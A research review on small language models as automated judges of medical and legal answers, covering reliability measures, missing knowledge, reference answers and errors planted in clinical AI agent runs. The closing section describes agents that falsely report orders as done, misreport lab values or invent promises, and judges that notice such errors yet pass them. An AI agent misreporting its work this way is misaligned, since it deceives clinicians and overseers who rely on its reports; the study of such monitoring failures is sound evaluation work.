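# Small language models as judges of medical and legal answers: missing knowledge and expert review

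## What an automated judge does and how its reliability is measured

An automated judge is a language model that grades or flags the output of another language model. Hospitals use language models to draft discharge summaries and answer patients' questions, law firms use them to draft memos and research notes, and somebody has to check the text. Checking by experts, meaning physicians, other clinicians or lawyers qualified in the matter, is slow and expensive. *Artificial Authority*, a review from the Mayo Clinic (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), describes a judge built on o3-mini, a commercial "mini" model of undisclosed size. The judge graded a summary of a patient's record in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. In another project in the same review, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements.

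Healthcare studies have only recently begun to use automated judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 7 such studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of these 134 studies, so most of the medical evidence concerns commercial models rather than models a hospital could run on its own machine.

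### What goes in and what comes out

The judge receives a prompt with a question, the answer to be graded and instructions. The prompt may also include a rubric (a written list of grading criteria), a reference answer (a correct answer, usually written by an expert) or source documents such as the patient's chart or a statute. The judge then generates text, often a short justification followed by a verdict in a fixed format, which ordinary software extracts. If the prompt doesn't supply the relevant facts, the judge can use only the information stored during training in its parameters, the model's numerical weights.

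The verdict can be a score for one text, a preference between two texts, or a flag that marks a defined fault. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested all three formats at a German university hospital. Two invented cases show how the formats differ. A patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a sore knee, and a model recommends ibuprofen with food, although combining ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. A worker in Germany asks how long she has to challenge a written dismissal in court, and a model answers three months, although German law gives her three weeks from receipt of the notice.

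| Format | Medical case | Legal case |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Rate the medical accuracy from 1 to 5." A sound judge returns 1. | "Rate the legal accuracy from 1 to 5." A sound judge returns 1. |
| Preference | A second answer suggests paracetamol and a call to the clinic. A sound judge prefers it. | A second answer gives three weeks. A sound judge prefers it. |
| Flag | "Does the answer contain an error that could harm the patient?" A sound judge returns yes. | "Does the answer misstate a deadline?" A sound judge returns yes. |

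The material a judge receives greatly affects how hard its task is. With a reference answer that gives three weeks, a judge can decide the legal case by comparing two texts, without knowing German employment law. Similarly, with a rubric line such as "warns against ibuprofen", it needs little medical knowledge to decide the medical case. If the warfarin appeared only in the patient's chart, a judge without the chart could not find the error. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that none of 49 studies assessed whether judges took such patient context into account.

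Of those 49 studies, 42 had the judge score answers one at a time and 7 had it compare pairs. A good result in one format is weak evidence of a good result in another. Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight judges (models whose weights anyone can download) of 24 to 235 billion parameters on German clinical texts. The judges' chance-corrected agreement with experts, where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 to 0.87 on scores for report summaries but 0.20 to 0.50 on preferences between discharge summaries. The order of presentation was part of the problem. When the researchers swapped the two texts, the judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their preferences, with MedGemma 27B, a small medically tuned model, at the upper end. The texts also differed between formats, so format may not explain the whole gap. Still, a hospital that wants a safety check should ask for results on flags rather than on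 scores or preferences.

### Why small judges, and what counts as small

Confidentiality is the main reason to keep a judge in house. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, could not send patient data from Lausanne University Hospital to outside services, so they ran the models on their own server. It had three graphics processors (GPUs) with 24 gigabytes of memory each, so they tested only models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. Lawyers must also keep their clients' information confidential. The *Technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026), from the council of European bar associations (CCBE), rates a machine on the lawyer's own premises as the most secure option.

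The guide also gives prices as of September 2025. About €2,000 before tax buys a computer that runs text models of 20 to 40 billion parameters at a comfortable speed, and about €8,000 buys a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. Running the most capable models as fast as commercial providers do would take around €6 million in hardware, plus about €50,000 a month for power. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, which covers a German university hospital, lists hardware, system engineering and energy among the costs of running a local model.

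A buyer who chooses a small model gives up capability. The CCBE places small models, used out of the box, well below the leading commercial ones. The Lausanne models, which did clinical work and did not act as judges, fit that description. The best of them found a planted fact in long discharge letters almost every time, but clinicians generally rated the models' decision support between dissatisfied and neutral. These results are a reason to test small models carefully as judges, but they don't show that small models judge poorly, since checking an answer and writing one are different tasks.

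No agreed size separates small language models from large ones. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the upper limit at a few hundred million parameters. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) says that no clear definition exists and uses fewer than 4 billion. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion, and *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts most models below 10 billion as small. Xu and colleagues put the usual limit at 24 billion.

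In the rest of this report, a "small judge" is an automated judge with up to about 32 billion parameters, which can run on one GPU. This limit is high by the standards just listed, but it is based on what the hardware can run. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 64 gigabytes and fits on the €8,000 card. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 16 gigabytes, though the CCBE warns of a moderate loss of quality and reserves full precision for safety-critical output. Commercial "mini" models are cheap, but they are a separate case because their makers do not publish their sizes and users must still send the text to an outside provider.

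### The measures, and a judge that is right 98% of the time

If an expert's verdict is taken as the truth, the reliability of a judge that flags answers as faulty can be calculated from four counts: faulty answers flagged, faulty answers passed, sound answers flagged and sound answers passed.

- Sensitivity is the share of truly faulty answers that the judge flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the judge flags.
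- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that are truly faulty.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance, (p − c) / (1 − c). Here p is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement that two graders would reach if each kept its own rate of flagging but flagged at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.
- AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random faulty answer as worse than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gives 0.5.

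Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, an expert labels 20 of them dangerous, and a judge passes all 1,000. The judge agrees with the expert on 98% of the answers but catches none of the dangerous ones. Chance agreement is also 98%, because a judge that never flags anything will match the expert that often regardless of what the answers contain, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 0. For comparison, suppose a second judge flags many answers and a third flags few.

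| | Passes everything | Cautious | Sparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers flagged (of 20) | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Sound answers flagged (of 980) | 0 | 98 | 5 |
| Agreement with the expert | 98% | 90% | 98.3% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Positive predictive value | undefined | 16% | 62% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

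The cautious judge has the lowest plain agreement of the three, although it is the only one that catches most of the dangerous answers. Kappa gives a low score to the judge that passes everything, but its highest score goes to the sparing judge, which misses 12 of the 20 dangerous answers. Because most answers are sound, an average over all of them can hide errors on the dangerous ones. The cautious judge leaves more work for an expert, who would have to read 116 flagged answers to find 18 dangerous ones. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports a similar judge that caught every answer physicians found unsafe, with a positive predictive value of 15%.

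The same reversal appears in real data. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges at Meta on 1,000 items, 83 of which broke a safety rule. One missed 20 violations and agreed with the correct labels 85% of the time; the other missed 36 but agreed 90% of the time. They recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and the share of sound items passed, because it does not depend on how rare faults are. Even this measure is a compromise for a safety check, because it gives the rate of missed faults, such as overdoses, the same weight as the rate of needless warnings.

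Pakull and colleagues found that high median agreement concealed large differences in sensitivity between judges of clinical text. The judges searched 710 segments of letters to cancer patients for errors that oncologists had graded as major or critical. Median agreement was about 0.84 on a statistic related to kappa that works better with rare labels. Sensitivity ranged from 13% for MedGemma 27B to 90% for Qwen3 235B, a large judge, and the setup with the highest sensitivity had the lowest agreement, 0.52. MedGemma scored 13% with a prompt that spelled out the annotation rules, and its sensitivity was about ten points higher with the plain prompt.

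Scores on a scale have a similar weakness. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) covers 1,600 summaries, 86% of which had a median expert rating of 5 out of 5 for fluency. A judge that always returned 5 would therefore match the experts 86% of the time. The judges tested, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, matched them on 13% and 25% of summaries. Yet their unrounded scores correlated modestly with the experts' ratings, which a constant 5 cannot do.

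Correlation, the usual measure for scores, can overstate how well a judge agrees with an expert. If a judge scores every answer exactly one point higher than the expert, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a test on general tasks, 36 of 54 judges passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 also passed on kappa. Gemma 3 27B, a small judge, came third by correlation at 0.879, practically level with the 70-billion-parameter model in first place. Repeatability is even weaker evidence of agreement. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small local judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of human raters.

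These figures also depend on the expert verdicts used to calculate them. Physicians disagree with each other, and so do legal graders. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, an automated judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Many studies use few experts or none. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 13 used no human evaluators, and the rest used a median of three. They point out that if the only check on a judge is another model with similar training, high agreement may mean that both lack the same knowledge.

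### Ranking systems, scoring answers, catching danger

An automated judge may be used to rank several AI systems, score a single answer, or catch a rare dangerous error. Studies often report one figure for its reliability, even though success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others.

A judge's errors matter least when it is used to rank systems. According to a formula from Collot and colleagues, if a system gives faulty answers at rate x, a judge with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f will flag a share s·x + f·(1 − x) of its answers. The measured gap between two systems is therefore the true gap multiplied by s − f, which keeps its direction as long as s is greater than f. If two systems give dangerous answers 2% and 5% of the time, the sparing judge from the table flags 1.3% of the first system's answers and 2.5% of the second's. It ranks them correctly even though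 it misses 60% of the dangerous answers.

This works only if the judge is equally reliable on every system's answers. If its sensitivity were 10% for the worse system, perhaps because the judge and that system share a model family and the same gaps in knowledge, it would flag only 1.0% of that system's answers and the order would reverse. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the apparent order of the tested models on one safety measure similarly changed once the researchers excluded judges from each model's own provider.

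Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared judges' single verdicts and system rankings with users' votes on the same 4,000 comparisons of general chatbot answers. Two low-cost commercial judges of undisclosed size, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 on single verdicts. Their rankings of nine systems were still close to the users' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A third low-cost judge, GPT-6 Luna, had a rank correlation of 0.17. A judge with poor single verdicts can therefore still rank systems well, but this is not guaranteed.

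A high rank correlation can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that a high correlation is easy to reach when the systems differ widely in quality and harder when they are close. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal tasks, four large commercial judges ranked the models almost identically (a concordance of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect match). That figure measures only how well the judges agree with one another and includes no grades from lawyers. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, takes the better approach of reporting the ranking of systems separately from agreement on single solutions.

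For single answers, the relevant figures are kappa or the typical distance from the expert's score, measured on the kind of text the judge will be used on. For rare dangerous errors, they are sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, but a sample of ordinary answers contains too few such errors to estimate sensitivity precisely. The cautious judge caught 18 of 20 dangerous answers, so its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between about 70% and 97%. Checking another thousand ordinary answers would add only about 20 dangerous ones. Researchers therefore collect or plant far more errors than ordinary use would produce, and must then recalculate the positive predictive value for a realistic error rate. The correction can be large. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 5% of actions were faulty, and 25% if 1% were.

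## Judging answers to questions the judge cannot answer itself

A judge without a reference answer has to supply the correct answer from its own parameters. For example, if a worker asks how long she has to challenge a dismissal under German law, the judge can reject "three months" only by identifying the deadline as a claim that matters, recalling the three-week rule from its training, and comparing the two. If it never learned the rule, or learned a wrong one, the comparison cannot expose the error. The prompt still requires a verdict, so the judge bases it on fluency, confident tone and whether the answer fits the question, and "three months" does well on all three. Li, Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in healthcare studies, where judges often confuse an answer's presentation with its substance.

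Missing knowledge can also cause false alarms. Suppose the chart of the patient with the sore knee lists Coumadin, a brand name of warfarin. A judge that does not know the two are the same drug may miss the danger of ibuprofen, and it may also flag "warfarin" in a correct note as invented. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that judging clinical notes takes knowledge of equivalent drugs and terms that a model's parameters may not reliably hold. It adds that a judge prompted to treat every statement without a literal source as invented will flag sound clinical inferences.

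An early comparison with experts fits this account but doesn't prove it. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, a large commercial model, chose the better of two answers to 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists judged the same pairs of answers in their own fields.

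| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. The paper's abstract reports the higher figures, from the version told to act as an expert, but a gain of four points is only one question in 25. The written explanations are more informative than these figures. Experts objected to false or harmful statements, such as a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms, while GPT-4 often overlooked them and favoured the more detailed answer. This could be due to a lack of knowledge or, as the researchers suggest, to training on the preferences of lay people. Distinguishing between these explanations requires finding out which questions the judge can answer.

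### Finance questions with and without an expert's answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) did this for business and finance. Questions in that field, like those in medicine and law, need specialist knowledge, and they have answers that are plainly right or wrong. Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions, such as how to account for a lease, with worked reference answers, and spent about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers corrected 15 that were wrong or badly reasoned.

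Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Each response received three human grades, and a single wrong step made it incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear majority grade. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered each question correctly. Each judge graded the responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer.

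The table gives each judge's Cohen's kappa with the human graders. Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B are small judges, and Yi 1.5 is just above the size limit.

| Judge | Judge's own answer right, no reference | Judge's own answer wrong, no reference | Judge's own answer wrong, expert reference | All questions, no reference | All questions, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
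| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, both small judges were close to chance on questions they had got wrong. The large judges did little better, but small models have this problem more often because they get more questions wrong. Human graders accepted 68% of GPT-4o's own answers to the finance questions, 52% of Phi-4's and 46% of Qwen's. Without a reference, Qwen was therefore grading answers to more than half of the finance questions without being able to answer those questions correctly itself.

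Questions that a judge gets wrong are probably harder in general, and may be hard to grade for reasons other than the judge not knowing the answer. The expert reference helps to rule this out, because it changed only the information in the prompt, and Phi-4's agreement with the human graders on the same questions rose from 0.03 to 0.56. The size of the gain is less certain, because the graders had the same reference and were told to grade by it even if they spotted an error in it. Sharing their standard probably raised the judge's agreement with them.

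A weaker judge with a good reference did better than a stronger judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with the expert's answer, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own unchecked answer as the reference. A reworded prompt gave almost the same figures. If a hospital's patients keep asking the same questions, having an expert spend an hour on a reference answer may improve the checking more than using a larger model would.

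The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, averaging over all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with the expert's answer, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer after humans had confirmed it, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with a reference to which humans had deliberately added an error. An expert can therefore save time by checking a model's draft, but an unchecked draft may be worse than no reference.

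### Knowing the answer and still passing the error

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a much looser connection between a model's exam score and its quality as a judge than the finance results might suggest. They tested 11 judges, including three small ones (Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), on 21 tasks. The judges answered the questions themselves and also graded other models' answers without a reference answer.

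Results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, show a gap similar to the one in finance, but this gap overstates the role of knowledge. On 1,400 of the test's questions, Gemma 3 27B had an F1 score of 89 where it could answer the question and 44 where it could not. F1 combines the share of passed answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were passed. The judges were too ready to call answers correct, and the three Gemma models passed 16 to 17 percentage points more answers than they should have. Such a judge does well on correct answers whether or not it knows the relevant fact, and badly on incorrect ones, so its score depends heavily on how many of the answers are correct.

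Lin and colleagues corrected for this by holding constant whether the graded answer was right. The remaining correlation between answering a question and judging answers to it correctly was 0.13 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.19 for the 12B model and 0.24 for the 27B model. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. Even Llama 3.1 405B, a very large judge, recognized only around 60% of wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that it had answered correctly itself. This is the worrying case for a safety check, because the judge passed many wrong answers even though it could produce the right ones.

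One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. This raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it also improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than half of the questions, but not those of weaker judges. Krumdick and colleagues found that on questions GPT-4o could not answer, its kappa when choosing between a right and a wrong response was 0.30 without a reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. Answering first helps a judge use facts it already has, but if it has a fact wrong, it grades responses against its own error.

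### When the judge overrides the reference

An expert's reference can make up for a judge's missing knowledge only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving 13 judges deliberately wrong references. They took questions from four general-knowledge and science datasets and replaced each correct reference with another name or term. Some replacements were plausible, such as a different goalkeeper for a question about goalkeepers, and others were random, such as an unrelated person. The judges had to decide whether an answer matched the reference they were shown. Half of the answers did, so guessing would score 50%.

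The judges in the table below scored between 91% and 99% on the science questions when they had the correct references. The table shows how many percentage points they lost when the references were wrong.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 49.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
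| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The first three are small judges. The typical failure was to reject an answer that matched the reference exactly. Lee and colleagues ruled out poor reading and failure to follow instructions with a further test. When they used the judge's own mistaken answer as the replacement, the loss almost disappeared. This showed that the judges could compare an answer with the reference, but often used their stored answer instead when the reference contradicted it. Losses were larger when the replacement was a famous person and smaller on questions about facts that change quickly.

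Qwen 2.5 32B lost more than the smaller 7B model of the same series, possibly because a larger model holds more facts that can conflict with a reference. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on random replacements in science from 49 to 34 points, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B did far better than the ordinary one, which makes it the more promising choice for a hospital or law firm running a small judge with references.

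In medicine and law, the danger is greatest when a rule changes after the judge is trained. If a legislature shortened a long-standing deadline, an expert's reference would give the new deadline, but the judge would have learned the old one. The new deadline is a plausible value, so the smaller losses in the right-hand column are the better guide. On two of the other datasets, Qwen 2.5 32B lost about one point or less with plausible replacements. The science questions are probably closer to the deadline example, because they concern stable facts that models have learned thoroughly.

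These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges often followed a wrong reference and so rejected correct answers. The results probably differ because the judges had memorised some facts more firmly than others. A wrong answer to a basic science question contradicts something a model has memorised, whereas an altered step in a lease calculation does not. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges correctly overrule a faulty reference. But a hospital that has paid experts to write references will usually want the judge to follow them.

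A judge needs medical knowledge even when it has a correct reference and follows it. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large judge, to grade answers to open-ended exam questions. The official answer was sometimes only one of several correct ones, so the judge had to recognise valid alternatives. Six medical experts graded 200 answers each using the same reference, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.65. The experts concentrated on clinically relevant errors, while the judge relied more on overlap in wording with the reference and often missed errors that were outside the reference or depended on context. In the warfarin case, an answer could repeat everything in the reference and then add a dangerous dose that the reference doesn't mention. The problem also arises in law, where a judge grading a Polish legal examination overrated the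 answers even though it had the official analysis.

### Small judges that agreed with the answer key

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports the best results for small judges. The researchers tested 16 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, with 64,824 verdicts for each judge and setting. The answers came from two other models. A program they call the oracle determined the correct verdict by comparing each final answer with the answer key. Phi-4 14B agreed with the oracle 89.55% of the time, Qwen 3 14B 89.51%, and Phi-4-mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, 88.22%. None of them had been specially trained as a judge.

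Small judges can therefore do this work with little computation. Phi-4 did best when its verdict was limited to ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and letting it reason at length lowered its overall accuracy to 87.17%. For a test set with a fixed answer key, such as a multiple-choice medical exam, a model like this may be all a hospital needs.

However, every judge in *SLMJURY* had the correct answer in its prompt. The main task was to check whether two final answers matched, which requires little knowledge of the subject. Phi-4 was also a judge in the finance experiment, where its kappa was 0.72 when it was given the expert's answer, higher than GPT-4o's, and 0.27 when it was not. The two studies agree on what a small judge can do with a reference, but only the finance study tested judges without one. Laddha and colleagues call judging without a reference a distinct and harder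 task, and leave it to future work.

A patient's question to a hospital chatbot usually has no reference answer. Even if an expert has written one, a clinical or legal answer is rarely a single number or letter. It may give the right drug but the wrong dose, or the right time limit but the wrong start date. The small judges were already weaker on questions whose answers could not be calculated. The best ones scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 95.9% on mathematics to 58.7% on general reasoning when it had to answer in ten tokens.

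Open-ended scoring also changed which judge was best. Phi-4 came first on the questions with an answer key but ninth when the judges scored 80 chatbot conversations. Its scores for those conversations had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the scores of two much larger models. On summaries, its correlation with human ratings was 0.52, the highest of the 16 judges. Laddha and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to medical or legal reasoning.

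The judges' accuracy was also high partly because many of the answers were correct. On GSM8K, one of the mathematics sets, the two models tested solved 95% and 82% of the problems, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right about 89% of the time. The best judges did better than this on mathematics, but their accuracy doesn't show how many of the wrong answers they caught.

### When the judge and the judged model lack the same fact

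The problem is worse when the model that wrote the answer has the same gap in its knowledge as the judge, because it then makes errors that the judge cannot detect. Suppose two models have wrongly learned that the German deadline is three months. If one gives that deadline in an answer and the other approves it, their agreement looks like confirmation. Li, Akhtar and colleagues call this the shared ignorance problem. They expect it to be most serious for rare diseases and for patients who are poorly represented in the training text, most of which comes from English-language academic hospitals in Western countries.

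The extreme case is a model that grades its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly passed their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The difference was especially large when the judges had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and an expert's reference reduced it. Shared gaps in knowledge would produce this pattern, but a preference for familiar wording could too.

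Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Li, Akhtar and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among three judges that are each wrong with probability p. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Suppose each judge is wrong with probability p, and a majority vote of independent judges is wrong with probability P. If the judges' errors have correlation r, the probability that the vote is wrong rises to roughly P + r(p − P). With p = 0.15, a vote of three judges would be wrong about 6% of the time if their errors were independent and about 11% if r = 0.6. At r = 1, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge. The value of 0.6 is an assumption based on a comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. That rate is not quite the same as a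 correlation.

Combining small judges into panels improved accuracy very little at best in *SLMJURY*. Laddha and colleagues tested every panel of three from the five best judges. The best panel reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. That panel included models from two developers, so mixing model families does not guarantee independent errors. Having the judges debate their verdicts lowered accuracy in every setup tested.

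Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend choosing a judge from a different family than the model it checks. This is sensible but has limits, because developers train their models on much of the same text. It may help least when a small judge checks a large model. The small model stores fewer facts, so it probably lacks most of the facts the large one lacks, even if a different developer made it. A correct reference answer, or guidelines and statutes retrieved during judging, can supply facts that both models lack.

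Current validation practice is poorly suited to finding knowledge gaps that a judge shares with the model it grades. Of the 49 healthcare studies in the review, 36 used judges from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 of those used no other family. Only two studies tested whether a judge favoured output from its own family. Only five studies used 20 or more human evaluators, and six did not state the evaluators' qualifications. The typical panel of three experts can check whether a judge's verdicts are reasonable on common cases, but it is unlikely to cover the rare diseases and unusual patients where shared gaps are most likely. The judge never flags an error that both models miss, so experts will find it only if they also grade a sample of the answers that the judge passed.

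## Clinical errors planted in the actions of an AI agent

A researcher who plants errors knows where they are and doesn't need experts to find them. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Neda Ghafouri of the University of Central Florida planted errors in the work of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The agents looked up laboratory results in a simulated patient-record system and ordered drugs, tests and referrals. Six open-weight models then judged the agents' runs. Five were small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the sixth, gpt-oss 120B, was large.

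### From a correct run to a faulty one

The agents worked in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 physician-written tasks that uses the de-identified records of 100 patients. Only three of these tasks required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 in which a patient needed potassium or magnesium. Two agents, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, each attempted every task twice, for 1,260 runs in total.

A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checked each step. Where there was no suitable agent run, Ghafouri used a scripted run based on the benchmark's reference solution. This gave 193 correct runs, 137 from agents and 56 scripted. She then made 416 copies of these runs, each with one planted error.

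| Planted error | What is wrong in the copy | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A lookup or order uses another real patient's record number | 60 |
| Wrong dose | A potassium or magnesium dose is ten times too high or too low | 18 |
| Wrong unit | A dose or recorded value has the right number but the wrong unit, such as milligrams for milliequivalents | 60 |
| Ignored result | The agent places an order that the laboratory result rules out, or omits one that it calls for | 60 |
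| Skipped check | The agent places an order without the laboratory lookup that must come first | 38 |
| Misreported value | The agent's reasoning or answer gives a value that contradicts the record | 60 |
| False completion | The agent reports an order as done but never placed it | 60 |
| Wrong code | An order has a valid code for a different test, drug or referral | 60 |

Fixed rules, based on a standard index of medication errors, assigned each error one of four levels of potential harm. Only 12 errors reached the top level, which covers permanent harm, life-sustaining intervention and death. Nine were tenfold overdoses, two were ignored laboratory results and one was a wrong code. No clinician reviewed the levels, so "top-severity" below means only that these rules put the error in the top level.

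### Comparing each faulty run with its correct twin

Each judge assessed the faulty run and its correct twin separately. Paired discrimination, or Δ, measures how much more often the judge flagged the faulty one:

Δ = (a − b) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, a is the number in which the judge flagged only the faulty run, and b is the number in which it flagged only the correct run. Suppose a judge assesses 100 pairs and flags both runs in 40, only the faulty run in 35, only the correct run in 5 and neither in 20. Its sensitivity is 75%, but it also flags 45% of the correct runs, so Δ is 0.30. A perfect judge would score 1, and one that flags every run would score 0.

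Ghafouri took this measure from Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), which planted errors in the runs of a simulated customer-support desk. One of the judges, Llama 3.1 8B, had a sensitivity of 99%, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones, and its Δ was about zero. Its 400 verdicts contained only 15 different explanations.

High sensitivity was also misleading for one clinical error, the skipped laboratory check. The six judges flagged an average of 95% of the runs with this error, but their Δ was no higher than 0.74, so they also flagged at least a fifth of the correct twins.

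### What the judge can see

Ghafouri varied how much of each run the judges received. The table shows averages for the six judges when they were prompted to examine each step.

| Material shown to the judge | Δ, final answer unchanged by the error | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged | Top-severity errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% | 21% |
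| Also the agent's lookups and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% | 0% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

The judges could not tell faulty runs from correct ones when they saw only the final answer. When the prompt asked only for an overall verdict, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. About three quarters of the planted errors left the final answer unchanged, so the judge received the same text for both runs, and no judge of any size could separate them. The judges also failed when the error changed the answer, because a false potassium value looks as plausible as the true one to a judge that cannot see the record.

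The judges failed here because they lacked facts about the patient, whereas in the finance experiment they lacked knowledge of the subject. Over all 416 pairs, Δ was about 0.38 when the judges saw the agent's lookups and orders, and about 0.78 when they also saw what the record system had returned. With the full record, including the agent's reasoning, it was 0.75. Rewording the instructions changed Δ by at most 0.10.

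The last column of the table is a poor guide on its own. Judges that saw the lookups and orders without the responses missed none of the top-severity errors, but they also flagged 39% of the correct runs. A hospital that compared setups only on missed top-severity errors would choose this one, and its clinicians would get many false warnings.

### Misreported values and the verdict "safe"

Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch. Without the record system's responses, the judges had nothing to compare the reported value with. Adding the responses raised Δ for these errors by 0.64, but adding the agent's reasoning as well lowered it by 0.18, to 0.45. The reasoning may have made the false value look like part of a coherent account, so a judge may do better on these errors without it.

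Missing evidence explains only part of the difficulty, because a judge can find an error and still call the run safe. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation included the fact that the reported value contradicted the record. A majority of the judges missed 18 errors in the top two severity levels, all of them misreported values.

Two other studies also found that judges can locate an error without flagging it. Some of Mohammadi's customer-support runs ended with an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. Qwen 2.5 14B, a small judge with access to every step, missed 41 of the 50 promises. In 11 of those 41, it mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation but accepted it.

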